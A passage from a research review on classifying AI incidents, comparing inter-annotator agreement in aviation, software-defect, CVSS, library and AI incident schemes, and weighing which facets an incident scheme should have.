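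O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested an even finer scheme, the US Department of Defense's version with 147 detailed codes. As a graded assignment, 123 naval aviators in a safety course read an account of either an aeroplane or a helicopter accident and chose the codes that applied. O'Connor required a reliability of 0.6, which for a yes-or-no code means that about 89% of the aviators must give the same answer. Most of the codes that the majority did not choose met this standard. None of the 17 codes that at least half the aviators chose (seven for the aeroplane accident and ten for the helicopter accident) met it.

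The aviators agreed about which codes did not apply. The physical environment codes, for example, had almost perfect agreement because hardly anyone thought they were relevant. Averaging agreement across all 147 codes would therefore make the scheme look better at identifying causes than it was. Two experts had chosen 21 codes for the aeroplane accident by consensus. The aviators agreed with them significantly more than chance on six of these codes and significantly less than chance on eight. O'Connor recommends fewer codes, clearer boundaries between them and more training.

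### Software defects

In Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which IBM introduced in 1992, people classify each software defect by answering several separate questions about it. *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* (Falessi and Cantone, 2006) uses a version with eight attributes, each with its own categories. ODC is based on the idea that people can distinguish a few separate classes more accurately than many overlapping ones. It is also meant to avoid questions that depend on a programmer's intuition, such as which stage of a project a defect arose in.

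In the experiment, 112 second-year students received six hours of training and then spent three hours classifying defects in 24 pieces of code. Each piece contained one planted defect, so all the students were classifying the same defects. The results indicated that people need training to agree and to keep the categories separate. Students may need more training than professional programmers, but many incident databases also rely on annotators who did not design the scheme.

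*The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) used kappa to compare how different people classified defects under a similar scheme, and concluded that the classifications were generally repeatable. This is encouraging for narrow technical questions about code the annotator can inspect. Severity seems harder to classify consistently. *On the Unreliability of Bug Severity Data* (2015) warns that the severity labels people give to bug reports are too unreliable to be a simple standard for judging automatic methods.

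### The severity of security vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) calculates a severity score from 0 to 10 from eight judgements about a software flaw. According to its specification, the score should not depend on who assigns it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this for version 3.1 with 196 people who were using some version of CVSS to assess vulnerabilities. Each person scored four vulnerabilities. The researchers chose common types of vulnerability and questions that experts had described as troublesome, so their results probably overstate the disagreement across all CVSS scores.

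One troublesome question is whether an attack requires "user interaction". According to the documentation, the answer is yes both when the victim must click on a malicious link and when the victim merely visits a web page where the attacker has planted code. In the first case 76% of respondents said yes, but in the second only 58% did. Respondents also split about 60 to 40 on "scope", which is whether a flaw affects components beyond its own security boundary, for all five vulnerabilities where the researchers analysed it. At that ratio, two people picked at random would agree only 52% of the time.

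Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. When 59 of them scored two of the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, 68% put at least one in a different severity class, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed class. There are only five classes, from "none" to "critical", so broad final categories did not compensate for unclear questions in the scoring.

Neither years of experience with CVSS nor participants' own rating of how well they knew the documentation made a difference to how often they gave the documented answer. Those who used the documentation while scoring did better, and those who correctly answered seven questions about its rules did better still. These are correlations, and all the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation. An earlier study by Allodi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with experience, but it left out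 the scope question. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the scheme itself is the more likely source of the inconsistency.

About 30% of participants had never read the documentation, which is spread over three documents. Under one of its rules, "availability" refers to a service's performance and operation, not to its data. Only 38% chose this answer, while 57% included data. The most common interpretation was therefore wrong, which is an example of Cooper's problem. A designer who settled such disagreements by majority vote would adopt this error as the rule.

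When a score is calculated from several answers, people may also choose answers that produce the score they expect. One participant admitted to choosing an arbitrary answer about how an attacker gains access, because it gave the low score that seemed right. Any AI incident scheme that calculates severity from other facets could have the same problem. Hiding the total until the annotator has answered every question might help.

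Organisations can also develop consistent habits of their own. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares CVSS scores for vulnerabilities with identical descriptions in the US National Vulnerability Database. Oracle, which had many such entries, scored them consistently. But consistency within one company doesn't show that another would give the same scores, as the library study found with two organisations that shared a thesaurus.

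### Which lessons carry over to AI incidents?

The lessons about the form of the questions should carry over best to AI incident schemes. In both libraries and aviation, people agreed less when they had to make finer distinctions. AI incident schemes can have broad categories with finer ones inside them if designers test both levels and publish statistics only at a level where agreement is good enough. Designers should also put each rule next to the question it governs. In the CVSS study, 77% of participants used an online calculator and only about a quarter used the official documentation, so they would be most likely to see a rule in the calculator.

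Clearer rules can't help annotators who lack the facts they need. Wunder and colleagues left the CVSS questions about impact out of their main analysis because the answers depended heavily on context. Participants commented 67 times that they lacked the context to answer those questions. They made that comment only nine times about scope, where the concept itself confused them. Questions about the cause of an AI incident may involve both missing context and confusing concepts. Annotators working from a news article may be unable to tell whether a system's error came from its training data, its settings or the way somebody used it, and they will guess if they have to choose anyway.

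Accident investigators usually have more information than AI incident annotators. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, point out that after a real military accident, a team gathers a large amount of information before it classifies the causes. Earlier tests had given individuals only a summary. AI incident annotators usually work from something closer to a summary, and the known facts can change after they finish. In the Kenwood case, the inspector general's findings came after the first news reports. An annotator who reads only those reports may disagree with one who also reads the findings, even if both follow the codebook perfectly.

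Ergai's results probably overstate how consistently annotators would classify AI incidents, because her participants started with one short statement per cause, whereas an incident annotator has to find the causes in several articles before labelling them. She recommends that future studies test finding causes, labelling them, and both together. An AI incident database could run a similar test by giving one group of annotators the full articles and another a prepared list of causes. If only the group with the full articles disagreed among themselves, the problem would lie in finding the causes, and rewriting the category definitions would not fix it.

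Library studies may be a better guide to working from published texts, but an indexer labels what a document is about, which the document itself usually shows. An incident annotator uses the document as evidence about an event, and even a perfectly indexed article may be incomplete or mistaken, for example about the incident's cause. The library findings on short vocabularies and equal numbers of labels should still apply.

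## How well do human annotators agree about AI incidents, and where do they disagree?

Published agreement figures for AI incidents and failures range from a kappa of 0.37 to a perfect 1.00, but the highest come from small samples and narrow technical questions. Agreement is usually moderate for incidents that researchers know only from public reports.

Jiao and colleagues had two team members separately label a random sample of 150 from their 1,331 incidents involving children. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. The annotators also used a yes-or-no "worst-case" flag to mark incidents where the reports couldn't confirm that harm had fully occurred, and agreement on this flag, measured by kappa, was 0.58. Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

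The alpha of 0.73 for harm mostly reflects agreement on the common categories. The scheme has eleven categories for harm to an individual child, but six of them account for only 40 of the 1,219 incidents that received such a label. A random sample of 150 would include about five incidents from those six combined, so the alpha is almost no evidence of whether people can recognise rarer harms such as financial harm or damage to a child's reputation. Both annotators also belonged to the team that developed the codebook, and outsiders might agree less.

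*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tests a different task, in which people decided whether each incident matched a precisely worded question instead of sorting incidents into categories. One question was about autonomous vehicles that cause injury or property damage. The other was about chatbots that encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when users in the United States seek support. For each incident, the raters answered "true", "false" or "indeterminate" on whether it involved the subject specified in the question and, separately, whether it involved the specified harmful event. The table gives the average kappa between pairs of people.

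| | Vehicles (three raters) | Chatbots (four raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Right subject | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Right event | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Full match on both | 0.56 | 0.68 |

On both topics, raters agreed more about the event than about the subject, perhaps because judging the subject depends on details that a news story may leave out. For example, the vehicle question covers only cars above a certain level of automation, and the chatbot question requires the user to be in the United States. The averages are rough because they come from only three pairs of raters on one topic and six on the other.

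*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller test, of a reporting scheme the team designed for attacks on AI systems. Two authors coded 16 incidents and revised the questions, and then three authors tagged five incidents with the new version. Because they could word their own tags, the team measured their agreement with the Jaccard index (Hooper's measure), which ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. Five incidents are enough to find badly worded questions but too few to show how the scheme would perform across a database.

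### Agreement on technical failures

Engineers who classify failures inside AI systems often have logs and internal reports. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorts 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025, in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers, into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, operations, and the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model. A rulebook lists typical problems under each cause, such as memory leaks under the inference engine.

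Two raters tried a draft of the rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, settled their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then divided the incidents among themselves. To check the labels, Ranganathan and colleagues relabelled 31 incidents, about six from each engineer, and kappa was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. They reported raw agreement of about 90%, but because roughly 60% of the incidents were inference engine failures, a kappa of 0.89 implies 29 matches out of 31, or about 94%. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.83.

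*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) studies AI failures that go undetected because the usual measurements look normal. Bajaj sorted 50 failures into six classes, including model drift, integration, and safety and compliance. An outside engineer then labelled 20 of them using only the class definitions and incident descriptions, and matched Bajaj's label on all 20, a perfect score.

Even with 20 matches out of 20, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 83%, which would give a kappa of about 0.79. The wording of the descriptions may also have made the labels easy to guess. A keyword program that Bajaj tuned on the same incidents reproduced 49 of the 50 labels from the titles and descriptions alone. Bajaj also discloses that the engineer had written a related study cited in the paper, so the two may already have thought about failures in similar ways.

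*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed breakdown. It covers 536 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to complete web tasks, such as finding information or changing a page. Three annotators with software engineering backgrounds practised on examples with known answers, then separately read the full log of each attempt. They identified the earliest step where the error could have been addressed and marked which of four categories applied.

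| Question | Fleiss' kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| What type of step failed? | 0.81 | 91% |
| Did the system leave a runtime problem unresolved? | 0.72 | 79% |
| Did it violate a constraint of the task? | 0.70 | 91% |
| Were its plan, action and outcome inconsistent? | 0.69 | 83% |
| Did it repeat itself or stall? | 0.37 | 69% |
| Which exact set of categories applied? | 0.57 | 52% |

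The four category kappas average 0.62, which would have hidden the problem with repetition and stalling.

Luan and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.62 for annotators' choice of primary category, which is hard to reconcile with their other data. Pairs of annotators agreed on the primary category 90% of the time. For kappa to be only 0.62, they must have given about 85% of their primary labels to a single category. Yet no category has more than 38% of the final primary labels, and the final labels should resemble the annotators' because the final annotation adopted at least one annotator's complete answer in 436 of the 536 cases. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

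### How labelling an output differs from labelling an event

Developers of safety tests also ask people to apply hazard categories, but to model outputs instead of events. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) includes the guidelines for annotators who read prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses for MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, and decided whether each response was unsafe. The benchmark's designers had already assigned each prompt to one of seven hazard categories, such as hate or violent crime. They also told annotators to assume that the user was in North America or Western Europe and talking to a general-purpose assistant.

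The annotators therefore never had to choose a hazard category or identify the setting. In a later version, *AILuminate* (2025), responses still take their category from the prompt. The scoring assumes that each unsafe response belongs to one category, although a response can be hazardous in several ways. Among other improvements, the developers plan to give annotators better instructions and assign more annotators to each response.

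*DANGERLENS* (2026) reports high agreement on a similar task. One trained annotator rated 700 pairs of prompts and candidate outputs on eight hazard dimensions, and a second rated 100 of the same pairs. Their ratings fell within a preset tolerance of each other 94% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, which can be high when near misses count as matches. On a four-point scale with a tolerance of one point, for example, two people who rated at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

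An annotator labeling an output can see all of it, but one labeling an incident must also reconstruct from reports what people did with the output and what happened to them. Jiao and colleagues include the case of a 14-year-old who talked with a companion chatbot for months before he died by suicide. They coded the harm as loss of life and the failure as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold, so an annotator could label every message correctly and still miss the incident.

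An output can also be unsafe without counting as an incident. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for reports that fit the chatbot question in *A pragmatic classification framework* and found 12 full matches from 2025. Three described safety tests in which researchers elicited dangerous responses. Whether such a test is an incident depends on the database's definition. High agreement about whether outputs are unsafe is therefore weak evidence that people would agree about incidents.

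### Missing facts

Some disagreements arise because the incident reports lack the information annotators need. Jiao and colleagues included an incident only if the reports had enough detail to code a harm and a failure mode. For 112 incidents (8.4%), the reports still didn't support any category of harm to an individual, so they left that field blank. The low agreement on their worst-case flag may have a similar cause, since annotators used it when the reports left the outcome uncertain.

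Better evidence wouldn't remove every disagreement. Luan and colleagues' annotators had the complete log of each attempt, yet their agreement on repetition and stalling was only 0.37. They also rated the clarity of the evidence as "low" when it was insufficient to defend an answer and "medium" when another interpretation was plausible, which helps to separate missing facts from unclear categories.

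### Overlapping categories

Jiao and colleagues' annotators agreed least when they had to distinguish between similar failure modes. They had trouble separating violations of contextual norms, such as putting a system into a setting where it is inappropriate for children, from failures to comply with regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Contextual norm violations and noncompliance together account for 625 of the 1,331 primary failures, so the first distinction affects much of the dataset.

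One case in the first group is Snap's "My AI" chatbot, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classify it as a violation of contextual norms. An annotator who knew of a child-protection rule the company had broken could reasonably choose noncompliance instead, because the same conduct can violate both a social expectation and a law.

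The harm categories overlap too. In the codebook, an Alexa voice assistant that told a child to touch an electrical outlet is an example of psychological harm, but a toy that tells a child to touch electrical components is an example of physical harm. The first example emphasises the system's influence on the child, and the second the physical danger. An annotator who learned the scheme from these examples would have no clear way to classify a similar case.

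### One choice where several apply

When a scheme allows only one cause, annotators need a rule for choosing among several true ones. Jiao and colleagues chose the failure most directly involved in the harm, while Ranganathan and colleagues chose whichever cause appeared first in the incident summary. When chatbots invented legal advice or citations, Bajaj and the outside engineer both classified the incidents by their legal consequences rather than by the model's error.

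Each rule can produce high agreement, but the three could give the same incident different labels. The Microsoft rule is the easiest to apply because it needs little judgement, but it makes the label depend on how the summary was written. Annotators who followed it perfectly would disagree about the cause of a failure if they read summaries that described it in a different order.

Allowing several labels avoids the forced choice, but annotators must then decide whether each label applies. Luan and colleagues' final annotations average 2.8 of the four categories per failure, and all three annotators chose the same set in only about half the cases. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, which classifies responses to incidents, two annotators chose identical sets for 27% of 300 records. According to *AI Harmonics* (2025), the AIAAIC repository's harm taxonomy also allows several types of harm per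 incident. This suits cases like Kenwood, but annotators must still decide how much distress is enough to count.

### Different thresholds

Annotators can agree on what a category means and still disagree about how serious or certain something must be to count. Sidhu and colleagues note that definitions of an AI incident differ over unrealised harm. The AIAAIC annotations used in *AI Harmonics* record whether a harm was actual or potential, which at least makes that judgement visible.

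In their codebook, Jiao and colleagues define physical harm as bodily harm, injury or loss of life, but they also include systems that physically endanger children, such as a robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus. In the Kenwood case, however, they required a bodily injury. If danger is enough, the guns pointed at the student also qualify as physical harm. Requiring an injury would exclude the robotaxi example unless the vehicle hit someone.

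Labelling repetition and stalling in Luan and colleagues' study also depends on a threshold. The agents must repeat equivalent behaviour after it is clear from the log that their plan can't succeed, so one justified retry doesn't count. The annotator has to decide when failure became clear.

The final annotations show how much this judgement matters. A fourth annotator reviewed each case and could overrule the other three. The first three marked repetition or stalling in about 21% of cases on average, calculated from their raw agreement and kappa on this yes-or-no question, while the final annotations mark it in 54%. The fourth annotator added this category in 86 cases where none of the others had chosen it, and may have noticed repetition that they missed or required less of it. Across all four categories, the fourth annotator also removed 69 labels that at least one of the others had chosen,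 including 16 that all three had chosen. The final labels therefore depend heavily on one person's judgement, and nobody has measured how consistently another reviewer would make the same changes.

### Different expertise and values

Bieringer and colleagues found the most disagreement in the fields about harm, where two of the three coders had much less background than the third. They concluded that the coders needed guidelines. The coders also disagreed about whether an attack could affect other AI systems, which has no standard method of assessment. More experience might reduce the disagreement about harm, but even specialists could differ about the effects on other systems.

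People who know the same facts can also disagree because their values differ. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) present a tool that searches for evidence of whether a risk applies to a particular use of AI. They argue that equally informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether, for example, unfair discrimination is a relevant risk for a car's voice-command system. The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on which harms people think deserve attention.

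In their test, three experts reviewed 50 records and answered "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear" to three questions about each. Pairs of experts agreed 72% of the time on average, before correction for chance. This figure doesn't show how much disagreement came from values, because the questions were narrower than the argument. One was whether a supporting text was relevant to a risk scenario. Incident annotators have an advantage over these experts because they label something that has reportedly happened. But they still have to decide whether a loss of dignity or a weakening of public trust counts as harm. If the codebook doesn't settle this, they will disagree in ways that more careful reading can't resolve.

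### Why the figures cannot be ranked

These studies do not show that Bajaj's scheme is the best or that Luan and colleagues' is one of the worst.

| Source | Records compared | Annotators | Possible answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues (harm) | 150, random | 2 | 11 individual and 11 wider harms | Alpha 0.73 |
| *A pragmatic classification framework* (full match) | Sample stratified by a model's answers | 3 or 4 | Match or no match | Kappa 0.56 and 0.68 |
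| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 | 3 | Open tags | Jaccard 0.71 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 31, random | 2 labels per record | 4 causes | Kappa 0.89 |
| Bajaj | 20, stratified | 2 | 6 classes | Kappa 1.00 |
| Luan and colleagues (categories) | All 536 | 3 | Yes or no for each of 4 | Fleiss' kappa 0.37 to 0.72 |
| Tirupathi and colleagues | 50, random | 3 | 3 answers | 72% raw |
| *DANGERLENS* | 100 | 2 | Ordered ratings | 94% within tolerance |

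A scheme with fewer categories gives annotators fewer ways to disagree. If Jiao and colleagues had merged contextual norms with noncompliance, annotators could not have disagreed about which of the two applied, but they would not have understood the incidents any better. Kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement, but not for a designer's decision to leave out a difficult distinction.

The type of record also matters. Ranganathan and colleagues used reports that engineers wrote after each failure, while Jiao and colleagues relied on whatever journalists, courts and regulators had made public. A company's internal rulebook might perform much worse on news articles.

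The way incidents are sampled can also change measured agreement. For the monitoring questions, the researchers drew separate samples of full matches, partial matches and non-matches, as judged by a language model. Full matches are rare in the database, and only two incidents from 2024 fully matched the chatbot question. A random sample would contain hardly any full matches, which could make kappa much lower.

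The same labels can yield very different agreement scores depending on the measure. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the two annotators' lists of labels matched exactly in only 27% of records, but their pooled Jaccard index, which counts partial overlap, was 0.66.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the same people worked on the same records. Luan and colleagues' annotators clearly had more trouble with repetition and stalling than with the other three categories, since the 95% interval for that category's kappa runs only from 0.31 to 0.44. The gap between harm and failure mode in Jiao and colleagues' study is less certain, because a difference of 0.06 on 150 records could easily be due to chance. Researchers comparing two schemes for the same facet would need similar annotators to apply both to the same incidents.

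## Which facets should an AI incident scheme have?

Designers have to choose a scheme's facets, the questions annotators will answer about each incident, before they can write categories or measure agreement. Too few facets leave out facts that somebody needs, while too many lead annotators to guess or never finish. Librarians have worked on this choice since the 1930s, and several of their rules also apply to incidents.

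### Facets in library classification

A facet divides things by a single characteristic. Age, for example, divides people into children, adolescents and adults. Earlier library classifications mostly listed every class in advance. The Indian mathematician and librarian S. R. Ranganathan (1892–1972) built an entire classification from facets, so that librarians could assemble each subject from standard parts. Hjørland's *Facet analysis* says this approach was inspired by Meccano, a construction toy Ranganathan came across in a London shop in 1924.

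Ranganathan sorted the parts of a subject into five fundamental categories: personality, matter, energy, space and time. Personality is roughly the main thing a work is about, and energy is an action or process. Hjørland (2026), in *Orthogonality and Factorization*, gives the example of a work about 1950s research in India on curing tuberculosis of the lungs with X-rays. Lungs and tuberculosis go under personality, X-rays under matter, treatment and research under energy, India under space, and the 1950s under time. A librarian can describe this subject precisely even if nobody had thought of it when the scheme was written.

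Ranganathan believed his five categories fitted every subject. The Classification Research Group, a British circle that developed his method, relaxed this claim. One member, Brian Vickery, proposed 13 categories for science and technology, and later work added others for particular disciplines.

The theory is hard to use in its original form. Hudon, in an encyclopedia article on the facet, cites a count of 42 canons, 13 postulates and 22 principles, among other rules. Spiteri (1998), in *A simplified model for facet analysis*, merged Ranganathan's rules with the Classification Research Group's into a shorter set. Five of her principles are especially useful for incident schemes:

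- **Relevance:** the facet serves the purpose of the scheme.
- **Ascertainability:** annotators can find out the answer.
- **Permanence:** the characteristic doesn't change. The country where an incident happened is permanent, but the status of a lawsuit about it is not.
- **Homogeneity:** all the categories in a facet come from the same characteristic.
- **Mutual exclusivity:** no two facets cover the same ground.

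The main practical advantage of facets is that they require fewer categories. Suppose a scheme covers 10 types of harm, 8 causes and 12 sectors. Three separate facets need 10 + 8 + 12 = 30 categories, while a single list of every combination needs 10 × 8 × 12 = 960. If designers add a sector, the faceted scheme grows by one category and the single list by 80.

Facets also make a scheme easier to test. The AIID's 1,460 incidents would average about one and a half per category if they were spread over a single list of 960 combinations, far too few to measure agreement on each category. A single list would also hide partial agreement, because two annotators who agreed on the harm and the sector but not on the cause would have chosen different categories.

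### Facets depend on what the designer thinks matters

Hjørland objects that designers can't find the right facets by logic alone. Chemists describe water as made of hydrogen and oxygen because research established that those are its elements. People in antiquity, who thought the elements were earth, air, fire and water, would have built a different scheme with equal care. Similarly, a designer who attributes accidents to faulty components will want a detailed facet for technical causes, while one who attributes them to organisations will want facets for supervision and procedure.

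Hjørland also doubts that facets are ever fully independent. Nationality and spoken language are different characteristics, but they often go together. In *Orthogonality and Factorization*, he concludes that designers can remove some of these dependencies, but that doing so often splits up concepts that specialists treat as a whole. An incident scheme could, for example, replace "wrongful arrest" with separate labels for the police, a detention and a mistaken identification. The labels would combine more freely, but a lawyer looking for wrongful arrests would have to search for all three together.

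Szostak (2026), in *Some Reflections on the State of the Field of Knowledge Organization*, replies that whether a classification works is an empirical question, and that it only has to be good enough to guide people to the information they want. People who disagree about how elephants came to exist can still agree on what an elephant is. Szostak and a colleague compared his own scheme with an established library classification on random sets of subject headings, and found that his could describe them much more precisely without longer codes, though an outside test would be more convincing. But in an early retrieval experiment that Hjørland describes, a faceted scheme did worse than its competitors until the testers entered each topic in several places.

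For incident databases, both are partly right. The choice of facets does depend on purpose, so designers should state the purpose of each facet. But a regulator and an engineer who disagree about why the Kenwood incident happened can still agree that police handcuffed a student. A shared scheme is most defensible when it records such facts for every incident and keeps them separate from explanations that depend on a theory of accidents.

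### How existing schemes divide up an incident

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed a harm scheme that annotators have applied to part of the AIID. The database's main technical scheme is Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which covers what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. In addition to domains of risk, the MIT tracker has a causal taxonomy that covers whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

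The OECD's template for incident reports has 29 criteria. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selected them from 88 criteria in four existing resources. Ten appeared in at least three of the four, and the other 19 add details that those ten leave out. But a criterion's appearance in several resources is weak evidence for including it, because several designers can adopt a question that annotators can't answer reliably.

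*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest scheme. It covers 487 records of failures and security flaws involving AI agents, systems that act through tools and delegated authority. The events were disclosed from 2022 to 2026. Kumar, HN and colleagues report that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they code it.

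| Subject | What annotators can record |
|---|---|
| Harm | CSET: tangible or intangible, then finer types. OECD: seven types plus "other". AIAAIC: one or more types. MIT: domain of risk |
| Realised or possible | CSET: event or issue, with near misses as a kind of issue. AIAAIC: actual or potential. Agent registry: realised or not. OECD: part of the severity scale |
| Severity | OECD: five levels plus "other". MIT: ratings for several kinds of harm |
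| Cause | GMF: technical failures. MIT: human or AI, intent, timing. OECD: the AI's relation to the incident, plus questions on data and models. Agent registry: who or what acted, and how the event began |
| Autonomy | CSET: three levels. OECD and agent registry: four levels |
| Setting | CSET, OECD and AIAAIC: sector. Agent registry: the part of the system involved, such as a browser or coding agent |

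*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains how CSET divides harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material and observable, such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm, usually can't be observed directly. If a child cries after watching a violent video, an observer sees the tears but not the harm, which could also occur without tears. Hoffmann and Frase argue that people identify tangible harm more consistently. This is plausible, and they had annotated about 100 incidents, but they offer it as an argument, not a measured result. The Kenwood incident is also hard to classify this way, because everyone present could see the handcuffs but loss of liberty leaves no material damage.

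CSET counts an event as AI harm only if it has four elements: an AI system, an entity that experienced harm or possible harm, the harm itself, and a direct link between that harm and the system's behaviour. Applying this definition can change how sectors compare. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, law enforcement has 16 incidents and education has 15. Among incidents that meet the definition, law enforcement has 14 and education has 6.

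The OECD's severity scale has annotators judge whether harm occurred and how bad it was in a single answer, because its levels are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Kenwood was an incident with no reported injury, but the student could have died. Annotators who choose "incident" don't record that danger, while choosing "serious hazard" leaves out the harm he suffered. The form lets them select both, but then they are no longer placing the case at one level of a scale.

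The OECD's question about how the AI system relates to the incident has a similar problem. "Direct cause" and "contributing factor" describe how closely the system was connected to the harm, while "human error" and "failure to comply with legal frameworks" describe what went wrong. Another option combines overreliance with intentional misuse, although trusting a system too much is different from deliberately abusing it. Two annotators could therefore understand an incident the same way and still select different options.

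Some OECD criteria also overlap. Human rights and critical infrastructure each appear both as a type of harm and as a separate checkbox. If annotators fill in one field and forget the other, users will find different incidents depending on which field they search.

Autonomy levels from different schemes aren't interchangeable. CSET numbers a fully independent system as level 1 and a system that only advises a person as level 3. The OECD's levels run the other way, from "no-action" to "high-action" autonomy. Kumar and colleagues label how independently the system acted during the event, regardless of what its maker advertised. That rule should help annotators more than extra levels would, because one product can act alone in one incident and wait for approval in another.

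### Four tests for a facet

Spiteri's principles help designers avoid badly formed facets, but they don't include a test of whether annotators will agree. Combining them with a measure of agreement gives four questions to ask about each candidate facet.

For each facet, designers should be able to name a user who would act differently depending on its value. A transport regulator, for example, needs a sector facet to find transport incidents. If the only reason for a facet is that someone might find it interesting, it can be added later.

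**Can annotators know the answer from the available evidence?** Designers can find out by labelling a random sample and counting how often the sources lack the answer. In the agent registry, the field for a system's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records, and in 390 of them the sources give no information about whether safeguards worked. A small trial would have revealed these gaps early. If the answer is missing from all 60 records in a random sample, it is probably available for no more than about 5% of the database.

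**Is it independent of the other facets?** Two facets can be logically separate even if their answers usually go together. The agent registry has one field for how an event became public and another for whether anyone suffered harm. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and accidents in actual use, but in only 5 of the 285 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. Both fields are still useful, because a researcher's demonstration can occasionally harm somebody. But an analyst who ignored the connection between them could misread a third field, the system's autonomy. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, 54% of records on fully autonomous systems involved realised harm, compared with 8% for assistants. That gap may at least partly reflect how the events became public, because 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records came from attacks or accidents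 in actual use, compared with 7 of the 83 for assistants.

Annotators can also create a dependency between facets. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how GMF annotators fill gaps in the public reports. They label the system's goal and infer the likely method from expert knowledge and earlier incidents with the same goal. They then infer the likely causes of failure from the goal, the method and similar cases. This is a sensible way to guess, but if annotators assume that a face recognition system works like earlier ones, an analyst may later mistake that assumption for evidence that nearly all face recognition systems work the same way and fail for the same reasons.

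Testing whether annotators agree on a facet requires independent labels. A second person checked every record in the agent registry but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement figures. Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, which could yield agreement figures for every field. Publishing those figures would help other designers more than another list of categories would.

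The remedy depends on why a facet fails. Designers can drop a facet that nobody needs and rewrite one that annotators interpret in different ways. If the answer to a facet is seldom available, they can use that facet only for well-documented incidents. If the answer follows from other answers, they can calculate it.

### Ten candidate facets

Measurements exist for only some of the ten obvious candidate facets. The other entries in this table are judgements that designers should check against their own records.

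| Facet | Main user | Available in public reports? | Likely overlap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm type | Anyone counting harms | Usually | Severity | Alpha 0.73 for incidents involving children |
| Harmed party | Regulators, advocates | Usually, for direct victims | Harm type | Little evidence |
| Severity | People setting priorities | Deaths often, distress seldom | Harm type; realised or possible | Poor for security flaws and software bugs |
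| Realised or possible harm | Anyone separating incidents from hazards | Often | Severity | Kappa 0.58 for a related flag |
| System | Developers, buyers | Purpose usually, inner workings seldom | Technical cause | Kappa 0.51 and 0.67 for two narrow definitions |
| Sector | Sector regulators | Nearly always | Harmed party | Little evidence |
| Intent | Police, security teams | Sometimes | Cause | Confusion between improper and malicious use |
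| Technical cause | Developers | Seldom | System | Kappa 0.89 with internal reports |
| Organisational cause | Deployers, inspectors | Seldom before an investigation | Technical cause | Little evidence |
| Autonomy | Designers of human oversight | Sometimes | Organisational cause | Little evidence |

Harm type passes the first two tests easily if annotators answer yes or no for each harm instead of choosing one. The harmed party should be a separate facet, because a category such as "harm to children" combines who suffered with what they suffered. Separating people whom the sources identify as harmed from wider groups that an annotator thinks were affected also helps. The AIID's tags for Kenwood include both the student and "educational communities", and the second tag is much more debatable.

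Sector is probably the easiest facet to annotate. The CSET charts contain 268 sector labels, of which only one is "unclear" and three are "other". This doesn't show that annotators agree, since two annotators can both be confident and choose different sectors. For example, an incident involving a school's security system belongs to education, but an annotator thinking about the police response could choose law enforcement. The codebook needs to specify that sector means the sector in which the organisation used the system.

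Severity is a poor facet for annotators to judge directly, even though almost everyone wants it. People disagree about whether a broken arm is worse than months of anxiety, and the OECD's scale also requires them to decide whether harm occurred at all. Annotators can more easily record deaths, injuries, days in detention and money lost, where the sources give them. Software can then assign a severity level by a published rule. The rule still contains a value judgement, but the designers make it once, instead of each annotator making their own.

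An intent facet is useful only if its question specifies whose intent and what they intended. A fraudster who clones a voice intends the harm, while a driver who ignores a warning intends the act but not the crash. Annotators using the MIT taxonomy choose between intentional and unintentional, and must decide for themselves whether intending the act is enough. The question "Did anyone use or attack the system in order to cause harm?" is narrower and easier to answer.

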